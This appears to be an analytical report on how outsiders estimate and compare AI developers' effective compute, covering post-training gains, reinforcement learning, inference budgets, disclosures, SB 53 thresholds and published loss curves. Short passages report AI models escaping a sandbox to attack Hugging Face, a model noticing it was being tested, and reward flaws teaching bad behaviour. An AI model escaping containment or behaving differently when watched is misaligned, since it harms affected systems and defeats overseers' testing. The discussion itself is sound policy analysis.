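*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea of a multiplier to improvements that developers make after pretraining. It calculates a "compute-equivalent gain" from benchmark scores instead of loss, so a gain of 5x means that the improved model scores as well as an unimproved one trained with five times the compute.

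The researchers estimated the gain from published results, without running new experiments. They looked for cases where an improved small model beat an unimproved large one, which gives a lower limit on the gain. For example, Meta researchers taught Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and arithmetic. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20x.

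| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (Toolformer) | over 20x on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9x on many benchmarks | none | 10x |
| Agent that searches over attempts (LATS) | over 10x on a coding test | none | about 80x |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | over 26x on a maths test | 0.05% | 200x |
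| Fine-tuning on cleaned technical text | about 5x on science, over 67x on maths | 10% | unchanged |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | over 3,900x on following instructions, over 130x on some language tests, none on many others | 0.31% | unchanged |

These figures are dated because they come from models of 2023 and earlier. The one-time compute needed for each gain was typically under 1 percent of pretraining compute, because none of the surveyed work used reinforcement learning on today's scale. The researchers had little confidence in any individual number but thought the collection was informative about the typical size of a gain.

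The method uses the same unit as the efficiency multiplier, so in principle the two can be multiplied. But the gain in the InstructGPT row is 3,900x or 1x depending on the test, so reducing it to a single number requires deciding how much each test counts. If instruction-following makes up half of the mixture and the other tests show no gain, the geometric mean is about 62x. If it makes up a quarter, the mean is about 8x. A developer could therefore change its effective compute by a factor of about eight by changing how much each test counts, without changing the model.

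More pretraining compute improves a model at almost everything, while many post-training methods improve it at one kind of task. A method that raises one benchmark score as much as 5x more pretraining compute would is therefore not equivalent to a 5x larger training run. Davidson and colleagues also caution that gains depend on scale, since asking for step-by-step reasoning helps large models more than small ones. They couldn't tell how much several improvements would give together.

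### A yearly factor

Forecasters often assume that post-training adds some factor each year instead of measuring it. Greenblatt estimates gains of 4.5x a year from all methods, and dividing by 3x for pretraining alone leaves 1.5x a year for everything else. Ho's best guess of 10x a year leaves 3.3x. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy similarly relied on elapsed time, treating six months of accumulated post-training improvements as a reason to test again.

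Post-training gains have not followed a smooth yearly factor. Over the seven months between GPT-4o and o1, the two factors give gains of 1.3x and 2x, but Epoch AI estimated a gain of around 10x by comparing the models directly on three science and maths benchmarks. The Sonnet models also improved unevenly, by about 3 points in the four months to version 3.6 and by about 8 in the next four.

A yearly factor for post-training gains cancels out of the ratio between two developers' effective compute, as an industry-wide rate of algorithmic progress does. It is therefore useless for comparing them, though acceptable for forecasting the industry.

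### Adding the compute spent on reinforcement learning

Another possibility is to count every operation, in pretraining and afterwards, as training compute. Reinforcement learning uses compute to generate attempts, often many for each problem, and then to adjust the model's parameters. A complete total includes both, along with any compute used to produce synthetic data. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it, even though the total for a single training run has become a poor guide to capability.

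Adding reinforcement learning compute to pretraining compute assumes that a FLOP of each is worth the same, which was far from true when reinforcement learning was new. Suppose a model takes 10^25 FLOP to pretrain and another 5 × 10^23 for reinforcement learning, and ends up as good as a model pretrained with ten times the compute and given no reinforcement learning. Total compute rises by 5 percent, but the model improves as if it had risen by 900 percent, so each FLOP of reinforcement learning is worth 180 FLOP of pretraining.

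That exchange rate wouldn't stay at 180 either. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. It scored 6.5 points higher than o1, which had scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o. If 15.5 points are worth 10x, another 6.5 points are worth about 2.6x, which makes 26x in total. In the example, reinforcement learning would now take 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and each FLOP would be worth 50 FLOP of pretraining on average. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a fixed weight fails, since the value of extra reinforcement learning depends on how much the developer has already done.

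A compute total also leaves out the quality of the training tasks. Two companies can use the same amount of compute on reinforcement learning, one with thousands of varied, well-checked tasks and the other with a narrow set that its model soon masters. An efficiency multiplier for reinforcement learning, measured against a shared baseline, should account for this difference, but nobody has published one for the leading companies.

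### Reading compute back from the finished model

A forecaster can also score the finished model and estimate how much effective compute models with that score normally have. This estimate reflects everything the developer did, including post-training methods it keeps secret.

The estimate depends heavily on which trend is treated as normal. On Anthropic's index, o1 scored 15.5 points more than GPT-4o. If effective compute grows 16x a year and scores rise 14 points a year, as they have since the first reasoning models, that gain equals 13 months of progress, or about 22x the effective compute. At the 6 points a year of non-reasoning models, it equals two and a half years, or about 1,300x. The direct comparison of the two models gave around 10x, lower than either. Estimating the compute that pretraining alone would have needed requires extrapolating a trend that few developers still follow.

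Small errors matter less when the forecaster skips compute and converts points directly into time. dprkay (2026) did this in *dprkay's Shortform* with METR's graph of Anthropic's scores. Two unreleased models on the graph have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay assumed that each pair were versions of a single pretrained model. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, which is about three weeks of progress at the graph's trend of 29 points a year, or six weeks at the industry's 14 points a year.

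Effective compute was meant to explain where an advantage comes from, but estimating it from a model's benchmark score loses that explanation. The estimate reflects how good the model is but doesn't show whether its developer used more chips, better pretraining methods or heavier reinforcement learning. It also counts training aimed at the benchmarks themselves as if it were general progress.

Whether a lead comes from pretraining or reinforcement learning may matter for safety. Kaplan argues that heavy reinforcement learning on a small pretrained model could be riskier than more pretraining, because a flaw in how one exercise rewards the model can teach it bad behaviour. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic put four models of different sizes through the same generation of post-training and measured their misbehaviour in automated audits. Misbehaviour scores fell steadily with size, from 3.19 for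 the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. Still, two developers with equal effective compute may need different amounts of time for safety work, so it is worth keeping a separate figure for pretraining.

### Compute spent when the model runs

Training compute leaves out the compute a model uses to answer a question. A developer can improve a reasoning model's answer by letting it work longer, or by generating many answers and picking one. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that AI laws largely assume that capability comes from larger pretraining runs, at a time when companies were turning to this kind of reasoning instead. Effective compute rests on the same assumption.

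The 2023 survey allows a rough conversion between inference compute and training compute. Choosing the best of 100 answers took 200 times as much inference compute and matched the gain from at least 26 times as much training compute. If that gain is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in inference compute was equivalent to about 4 times as much training compute. The figure was a little over 3 times for the LATS agent and about 9 times for step-by-step reasoning. These are lower limits from a few benchmarks, and the models were much weaker than today's, so the rate may be quite different now.

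A capability score describes a model at a particular setting. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a reasoning budget of 64,000 tokens, and o1 and o3 at the "high" setting. If developer A reports its best score at a budget ten times larger than B's, part of A's apparent lead comes from using more compute on each question. The fairest comparison would give both models the same budget, in operations or dollars, and repeat the test at several budget levels, since one model may be ahead on quick answers and the other on long ones.

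The compute needed to run a model also affects what a lead is worth in practice. A company can easily use 200 times as much compute on one question, but it can't do so for every question from millions of customers. A company with more chips can run its models at high-compute settings throughout its own research, so two companies with identical models may still get different amounts of research out of them.

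### Why loss and capability indices disagree about 2026

The mismatch between loss and scores reversed in 2026. OpenAI's loss began to fall four to ten times faster, depending on how METR fits the trend, while Epoch AI's index and METR's capability index continued on their earlier trends.

At the earlier rate of 10 points for each 0.028 fall in loss, the recent fall of 0.156 a year should add about 56 points a year. OpenAI's score on Epoch AI's index rose only from 152 with GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to 166 with GPT-6 Astra by September 2026, or about 19 points a year. The earlier rate may have been too high, but it would have to be about three times too high to explain the gap.

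One possible explanation for this is that models differ in how well they use extra output, a hypothesis that Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR put forward in a research note on 5 December 2026. Techkoll reports that they think the balance between this skill and text prediction has varied over time in OpenAI's models. Both indices allow models as much output as is useful, so a developer can raise its scores by improving how its models use output, even if their loss stays the same. If OpenAI's recent gains have come more from better prediction and less from better use of output, its loss could fall sharply while its scores stay on their old trend.

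The hypothesis would be easier to test with scores at a fixed amount of output, because under it any break should appear in those scores. If the hypothesis is right, a rival that watched only the index could underestimate a developer that leads in loss.

### How far apart equal pretraining can leave two developers

The gap is widest when one developer uses large-scale reinforcement learning and the other doesn't. GPT-4o and o3 are the closest available example, although both come from one company. They are 22 points apart on Anthropic's index and 18.5 on Epoch AI's. At 14 points a year, that is 16 to 19 months of progress. If effective compute grows 16x a year, the gap is roughly 40x to 80x, whereas the pretraining formula gives a ratio of about 1.

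Real competitors don't stay that far apart, because a method that works so well soon spreads. In December 2024 o1 led Anthropic's best model by 8 points on Epoch AI's index, or about seven months. Ten weeks later Claude 3.7 Sonnet was within a point of o1, with the same pretraining loss as its predecessors. GPT-5 led Claude Opus 4.1 by 6 points in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had closed that gap by late November. Outsiders don't know whether the two companies' pretraining was equal on any of these dates, so differences in pretraining may explain some of each gap. But nostalgebraist dates OpenAI's speed-up to 2024 and Anthropic's to late 2025, which suggests that much of each gap came from reinforcement learning.

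Once both companies use the same approach, the difference is probably smaller. The two Anthropic models with nearly equal loss in 2026 were 3.6 points apart, which is three months of progress at the industry's pace and about six weeks at Anthropic's own. So when two developers have equal effective compute in pretraining, a difference of a few months between their finished models is ordinary, and a difference of more than a year is possible if only one has found a new way to post-train. Such a lead can also shrink quickly. With Claude 3.7, Anthropic made up most of a seven-month gap in ten weeks, with no improvement in loss.

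## What can outsiders know about a developer's compute and efficiency, and how long do its methods stay private?

Outsiders can soon learn how capable a released model is by testing it, but they rarely know how much compute went into it or how efficient its training methods were. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* notes, for example, that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 without disclosing its parameter count, architecture or training data. Outsiders therefore have to estimate both compute and efficiency, and their errors are often as large as the leads they are measuring.

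### Estimating compute from chips and time

Outsiders can estimate the compute used in a finished training run the same way as for a developer's next run, by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the time and the utilisation (the share of peak speed achieved). Companies sometimes announce how many chips they have, but they rarely publish utilisation. Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning. With those ranges, an outsider who knew the chips and dates exactly would still be uncertain by a factor of 2.3 for pretraining and 4 for reinforcement learning.

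Old utilisation figures at least remain useful. In the forum exchange *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, one participant presented data showing that utilisation has stayed roughly constant, apparently because engineers' improvements only just keep up with the growing burden of communication between chips.

The number format is another source of uncertainty. Most chips perform about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, and Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many, so an outsider who guesses the wrong format will misestimate the number of operations by the same factor.

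Outsiders can also estimate compute from a developer's costs. Willison (2025) quotes the AI writer Ethan Mollick, who reported that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, and a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second costs $2 an hour, the money would buy 10 to 25 million chip-hours. At Epoch AI's utilisation for pretraining, the run would have used between 5 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a sixfold range even though Anthropic itself supplied the cost.

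### Estimating compute from model size and data

The other approach assumes six FLOP per parameter per token. For a mixture-of-experts model, an outsider counts only the active parameters, those the model uses for each token.

DeepSeek's technical report for its V3 model (2024) contains the inputs for both calculations. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training took about 2.8 million chip-hours. The chips could have performed 10^25 operations in that time at 10^15 operations a second, so their utilisation was about 33 percent. Utilisation was about 16 percent when measured against the chips' speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek used for part of the training. Both figures fall within Epoch AI's range, so the two methods give consistent results when a developer publishes the inputs.

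Outsiders have to guess the inputs to a closed model. Vladimir Nesov, who posts detailed estimates on the forum LessWrong, had put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He based this partly on how large a model Anthropic could run at a given price and profit margin, since larger models cost more to run. He also assumed that Anthropic had used the most efficient amount of training data for a model of that size. After Anthropic's statement in December 2026, he revised the estimate in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*.

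| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

Neither correction exceeds a factor of 2, but together they lower the estimated compute by a factor of 4.2. Model size counts twice because a developer trains a larger model on proportionally more text. Nesov also had to lower his assumed utilisation for running the models from 0.6–0.7 to about 0.4 to keep his estimate consistent with Anthropic's profit margins. If effective compute grows 16x a year, an error of 4.2x in one company's training compute changes its estimated lead by about six months.

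### What company-wide figures add

Outsiders know more about a company's total compute than about its individual training runs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch estimates the compute that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI use. Chip ownership is a poor guide to a company's compute, because some of these companies rent most of their chips. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, but considers such estimates more tentative than its usual data.

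Spending figures are firmer, but they don't reveal the size of a run. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per chip-hour and Epoch AI's utilisation figures, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs between $160 million and $370 million, or 2 to 4 percent of that quarter's spending, so one run more or less would barely change the total.

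Epoch AI also calculated the share of research spending that goes to the final training runs of released models. The share was 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 percent and 22.6 percent for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. An outsider who knew only a company's research budget could therefore misjudge its spending on final runs by more than a factor of 2. The shares of computing operations may differ from these shares of spending, because final runs and experiments often use chips with different efficiency.

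Extrapolating from a developer's past training compute can get even the direction of change wrong. Every GPT model before GPT-5 had used more compute than its predecessor, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

### What Anthropic disclosed

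On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish said that outsiders overestimate the size of Anthropic's training runs. He said that most of that year's Claude models, even some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP, and that some had taken considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that McCandlish acknowledged that publishing this would hurt Anthropic competitively but thought it too important to keep secret. According to backslashN, he later clarified that the figure includes post-training.

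McCandlish concluded that compute is a less accurate guide to frontier progress than people expect, because many recent gains have come from better algorithms. He thinks capabilities could improve faster as AI systems take over more algorithms research, even if training runs don't grow much. He still considers compute essential to AI research. He also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he cannot see their data.

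The disclosure left out most of the information needed for a comparison. McCandlish gave an upper limit for most models rather than a figure for each one. Nesov thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. If so, the limit doesn't apply to the models that determine whether Anthropic is ahead.

It is also unclear whether the figure includes compute that Anthropic spent on other models that helped train these. Anthropic trained Opus 5 partly on text that other models had generated, and Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 learned from the larger Mythos 5. Training a student model can take far less than 10^26 FLOP even if training its teacher took far more. Some of the smaller Claude models' apparent efficiency could therefore come from compute that Anthropic counted elsewhere.

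### What this means for legal thresholds

Lawmakers often use training compute to decide which models to regulate. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, explains that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial changes. The law does not adjust the total for efficiency.

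As methods improve, increasingly capable models therefore fall below a fixed threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 10x a year, a developer can use 10^25 FLOP to train a model that would have needed 10^26 a year earlier. The threshold also restricts developers unequally. If A's methods are four times as efficient as B's, A can train a model with four times B's effective compute and stay under the threshold.

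McCandlish argues that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP can miss capable models. According to IT之家, he said that Anthropic called this threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that it has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because a more efficient developer has a greater number of strong models between the two thresholds. Lowering the threshold would offset about two years of falling compute requirements if they fall 3x a year, and one year if they fall 10x.

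McCandlish also blamed the threshold for excluding an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a repository of open-source AI tools. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* confirms that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. But Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, links the gap to Governor Gavin Newsom's decision to veto a broader bill and sign a narrower one, so changing the threshold alone might not have brought the attack under the law.

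David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs because it could impose costs on smaller developers and so favour the richest laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models use about a hundred times more compute than that, or roughly 10^27 FLOPs. McCandlish's disclosure, four days after Sacks spoke, implies that most of the Claude models released that year used less than a tenth of that amount. Sacks's worry about small companies is reasonable, but a revenue test can address it. The California Department of Technology, which reviews the law's definitions, lists an existing test under which a "large frontier developer" must have revenues above $500 million a year.

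Regulators could also rely less on compute. McCandlish wants them to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. California's recommendations of November 2026 move in that direction. They would set baseline standards for all AI companies and let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). New York and Illinois also have frontier AI laws, so any weakness in compute thresholds may soon concern several states. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws.

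### The circularity problem

Even a perfect figure for training compute is only half of effective compute. Outsiders usually infer the other half by reading effective compute back from the finished model's score, which gives E(score), and dividing by training compute:

M = E(score) / C

But multiplying this M by C to get effective compute simply gives E(score) again, whatever the value of C. The lead becomes

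lead = E(score of A) / E(score of B)

Training compute cancels out of the calculation, so the developer with the higher score always has the higher effective compute, and the result is the capability ranking in different units.

Nesov's two compute estimates imply different efficiencies for a developer but don't change its measured lead. Suppose A and B have equally capable models, and the usual trend gives each an effective compute of 10^27 FLOP. A's inferred multiplier is 3.3 if it used 3 × 10^26 FLOP and 14 if it used 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The correction makes A look about four times as efficient, but its lead over B is 1 in both cases.

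The reasoning can also be circular in the other direction. An outsider who doesn't know a developer's training compute, C, may estimate it by dividing E(score) by the industry's average multiplier. Calculating the developer's efficiency from that estimate gives back the industry average the outsider assumed, so every developer assessed this way appears equally efficient.

McCandlish's belief that Anthropic is more efficient than its rivals faces a similar difficulty. Anthropic knows how much compute it used, but its estimates for rivals may be little better than the public ones, which were too high for Claude. Suppose A and B have equal scores, A knows that it used 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and outsiders estimate that B used 3 × 10^26. A appears to be about four times as efficient, but if outsiders overestimated B by the same factor as they overestimated A, the two are equally efficient. Anthropic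 may well be right, and it has other evidence, such as what newly hired researchers know about methods elsewhere, but the disclosure can't establish that it is.

An inferred multiplier is still useful if the estimate of training compute is independent of the score, because it shows where a developer's advantage comes from, but it can't be separate evidence that the advantage exists. Getting that evidence would require testing both developers' methods against one baseline at the same compute, or comparing their models' losses on the same text, which companies are only beginning to make possible.

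Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report how it allocates its compute, and says that the company plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. An evaluator with such access to two companies could compare their efficiency multipliers and publish only the ratio, without revealing the methods.

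### How methods spread

The multiplier also changes when a rival learns what the developer knows, most visibly through published papers. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute their inventors had needed. A limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, or to a cluster of eight H100 chips, would still have allowed about half of them. A company without a large cluster could therefore have discovered many of these methods even if nobody had published them. The most demanding innovations are becoming harder for such a company to discover, because the compute they require doubles every year.

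The catalogue can't show what the leading laboratories have kept secret, because it covers only methods in two openly documented models. It also counts every innovation equally, so the half that needed little compute may not provide half of the gain. Still, some public methods that needed little compute are valuable. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists published examples, including Muon, a newer rule for adjusting parameters that saves about half the compute. That factor of 2 is larger than the whole 1.5x lead in the earlier hypothetical case.

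Open-weight models spread methods more directly than papers do. Anyone who downloads one can inspect its architecture and build on its parameters. Its training data and procedure remain hidden unless the developer describes them.

Researchers also take methods with them when they change jobs. Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei co-wrote OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, then left to help found Anthropic. California, where many of the largest developers are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that would stop employees from joining a competitor. Departing researchers aren't allowed to take code or documents, but they will probably remember which experiments failed.

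Distillation lets a follower gain capability from a leader's model without learning how the leader trained it. The follower's measured multiplier rises, but the increase depends on the leader continuing to produce better models to copy. Distillation can therefore narrow a lead quickly, but it is a poor way to overtake the leader.

Data is harder to copy than an algorithm. The same forum exchange mentions Gopher, a language model that Google's DeepMind trained on about four million books, roughly twenty times as many as were used for a model it was compared with. One participant attributes this to Google's private collection of scanned books, which a rival could not have obtained by reading what DeepMind published about Gopher.

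### What a shared method does to the lead

Suppose a new method multiplies efficiency by s, and both developers adopt it. The lead becomes

lead = (C_A / C_B) × (s × M_A) / (s × M_B)

and s cancels. If A trains with 10^26 FLOP, B with 10^25, and their methods are equally good, A leads by 10x before they adopt a method worth 3x and by 10x afterwards. If the gain depends on scale, s differs between the two developers and no longer cancels.

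A's lead is still tenfold, but both developers have more effective compute than before. In terms of the old methods, B's has risen from 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and A's from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26. Pilz, Heim and Brown call B's gain the access effect and A's the performance effect. If a dangerous capability appears at 2 × 10^25 FLOP in these units, B can now train a model that has it, which a company would miss if it judged safety by its lead alone.

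### What a private method is worth

While only A has the method, s stays in the lead. Its value then depends on how quickly methods improve and how long they stay private. Suppose A and B have equal compute, and B learns every method that A discovers after a fixed delay and discovers nothing itself. The ratio of their multipliers is the improvement in A's methods over that delay:

| Delay before B learns a method | Methods improve 3x a year | Methods improve 10x a year |
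|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3x | 1.8x |
| 6 months | 1.7x | 3.2x |
| 12 months | 3x | 10x |

These ratios are upper limits because real competitors make their own discoveries. If B's private discoveries were as valuable as A's and stayed secret for as long, the ratio would be 1.

A six-month delay in B learning A's methods also gives A a lead of less than six months, because B's effective compute grows through larger training runs as well as better methods. If training compute grows 3.5x a year and methods improve 3x, B needs 2.8 months to make up the 1.7x difference. If methods improve 10x a year, the difference is 3.2x and B needs 3.9 months to make it up.

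Nobody has measured how long a developer's methods typically stay private, and outsiders are least likely to hear about the ones that stay secret longest. The spread of reasoning models gives one estimate. OpenAI released its first in September 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, with a paper describing its training, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February. OpenAI had kept its approach mostly to itself for four or five months after the first release, plus however long it had been using the approach internally. Its rivals didn't need a leak, because a successful model shows that an idea is worth pursuing. Methods that improve pretraining without visibly changing the finished product probably stay private longer, because rivals have less reason to look for them.

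How quickly methods spread also affects agreements to limit AI by monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN points to Plan A, a proposal under which developers would publish their training methods while inspectors monitored every cluster large enough to make dangerous use of them. If frontier models need less compute than the planners assumed, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous much sooner. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods cut the compute needed to a third, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. That is about 32,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of peak for 90 days. Another threefold improvement, once published, would reduce that to about 11,000 chips.

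## Can published loss curves put two developers on one scale?

Outsiders who estimate effective compute from a model's score are only restating the score in different units. Pretraining loss would be separate evidence, because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which raises scores a lot. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published their losses, which 机器之心 describes as among the most sensitive data a laboratory has. If the two companies had tested their models on the same text, a scaling law could convert the difference in loss into a ratio of effective compute. They used different texts, so the curves show how each company has progressed but not which one is ahead.

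### OpenAI's curve

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, meaning the models at the end of pretraining. The series begins with GPT-3.5 and ends with GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model. OpenAI scored every model on the same held-out code.

The table combines values from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary. The last column shows each loss as perplexity.

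| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 2.4 |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Level where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better compression, so a measure based on perplexity could serve as a shared benchmark regardless of how much of the research AI systems do. He says he doesn't know which capabilities will appear at 0.68 to 0.70. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Even when the measurement is sound, then, a gap of 0.02 between two developers can't yet be translated into a difference in capability.

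The post names four difficulties with the proposal. Losses are hard to compare across companies, loss has no direct connection to tests a developer could act on, it leaves out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows the loss floor. The first and last are the main obstacles to calculating a lead.

### Why the curve bends in 2026

In METR's analysis of 24 November, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham put the break in OpenAI's trend at February 2026, when loss began falling by about 0.156 a year instead of about 0.022, or 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased internal model out of the fit. At the newer rate, OpenAI would get from a loss of 0.76 to Pachocki's window in five or six months, compared with about three years at the older rate.

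A standard scaling law predicts that the fall in loss will slow, because each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. If the measurement is sound, OpenAI's effective compute must have started growing much faster, through larger runs, better methods or both. The chart can't separate these causes because it plots loss against dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of each company's fall in loss came from more computation. Anthropic has disclosed only that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP.

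#### Delayed work arriving at once

The acceleration may be a one-time event. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a series of forum posts, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model called Spud, from about March 2026, close to the date of METR's break, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI then trained a few progressively larger runs with computing capacity it hadn't been able to use well before. Outside estimates put a company's largest training runs at three to four months, which fits the five or six months that gw estimates between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. gw doesn't claim to know that this explanation is right, but considers it the one that others must improve on and faults METR for leaving it out.

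Mowshowitz's reading of the chart gives this account some support. GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, so the first part of the steep fall in 2026 only brought OpenAI back to a loss it had already reached.

However, a backlog of progress at the old rate can't explain the whole fall. Two years of it would lower the loss by 0.044, but the loss fell by about 0.14 between GPT-4o and the model at 0.76. Either the delayed research must have been much more productive than earlier research, or the larger runs must account for most of the difference.

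If OpenAI has a permanently faster way of improving its models, rivals without it will fall further behind each month. If OpenAI has instead used up a backlog, its curve should flatten again, and rivals would find it easier to catch up. OpenAI's next few models should show which explanation is closer to the truth.

#### A possible artefact

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the measurement itself produces the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out text. A small test set makes scores less reliable. But every model was tested on the same text, so an unusually easy or difficult passage would affect all their scores in much the same way and is unlikely to produce a sudden bend.

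Ord objects more specifically that OpenAI tests on code, which developers have emphasized more in training recent models. Loss on code would then fall faster than loss on ordinary prose, so the curve would exaggerate the general improvement. The bend could also reflect a change in the mix of training data.

Ivanov provides indirect evidence against Ord's objection. Across his 19 open-weight models, losses on web text, code and miscellaneous data correlated strongly, and his estimate of how fast capability rises at a fixed loss hardly changed with the mix of data he used. But open-weight developers may not have shifted toward code as sharply as OpenAI did. OpenAI could settle the question by scoring the same 13 models on recent prose and publishing the resulting loss curve.

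### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's losses, from Claude 1 in 2023 to the three unreleased models of 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model has a much lower loss than Anthropic's released models, so Anthropic's curve also ends with a steep drop. This is slight evidence, from only one model, that problems specific to OpenAI don't fully explain its acceleration.

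Anthropic also tests on code from its own codebase. Its Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet models had a loss of 0.279 and Claude Fable 5.2 has 0.237, whereas GPT-4o had 0.904. These losses are on different scales, since a single scale would implausibly put the 2024 Sonnet models several years ahead of OpenAI's best models of 2026.

Part of the difference comes from tokenizers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic cuts text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Shorter tokens are easier to predict individually, so the average loss per token is lower even if the model predicts the text as a whole no better. A common limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to it than OpenAI's. Several OpenAI employees replied that the company wasn't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers isn't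 hard.

Tokenizers probably explain only a small part of the gap. To lower GPT-4o's loss from 0.904 to 0.279 per token without predicting the text any better, OpenAI would have to split the same text into 3.2 times as many tokens. The rest presumably comes from differences in the text and the test conditions. Repetitive code is easier to predict than varied code, and a model predicts a file better when it has already seen the files around it.

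#### What survives the change of scale

oaoage reports that only the slopes of the two curves are comparable, and even that needs care. Suppose OpenAI reported its loss per byte of text instead of per token, with an average of four bytes to a token. Its yearly rates would change from 0.022 and 0.156 to 0.0055 and 0.039. The date of the break and the ratio of 7.1 between the slopes would stay the same. These features also survive if the test text contains some extra randomness that no model can predict, because this adds a constant to every score. The steepness of the curve does change with the unit.

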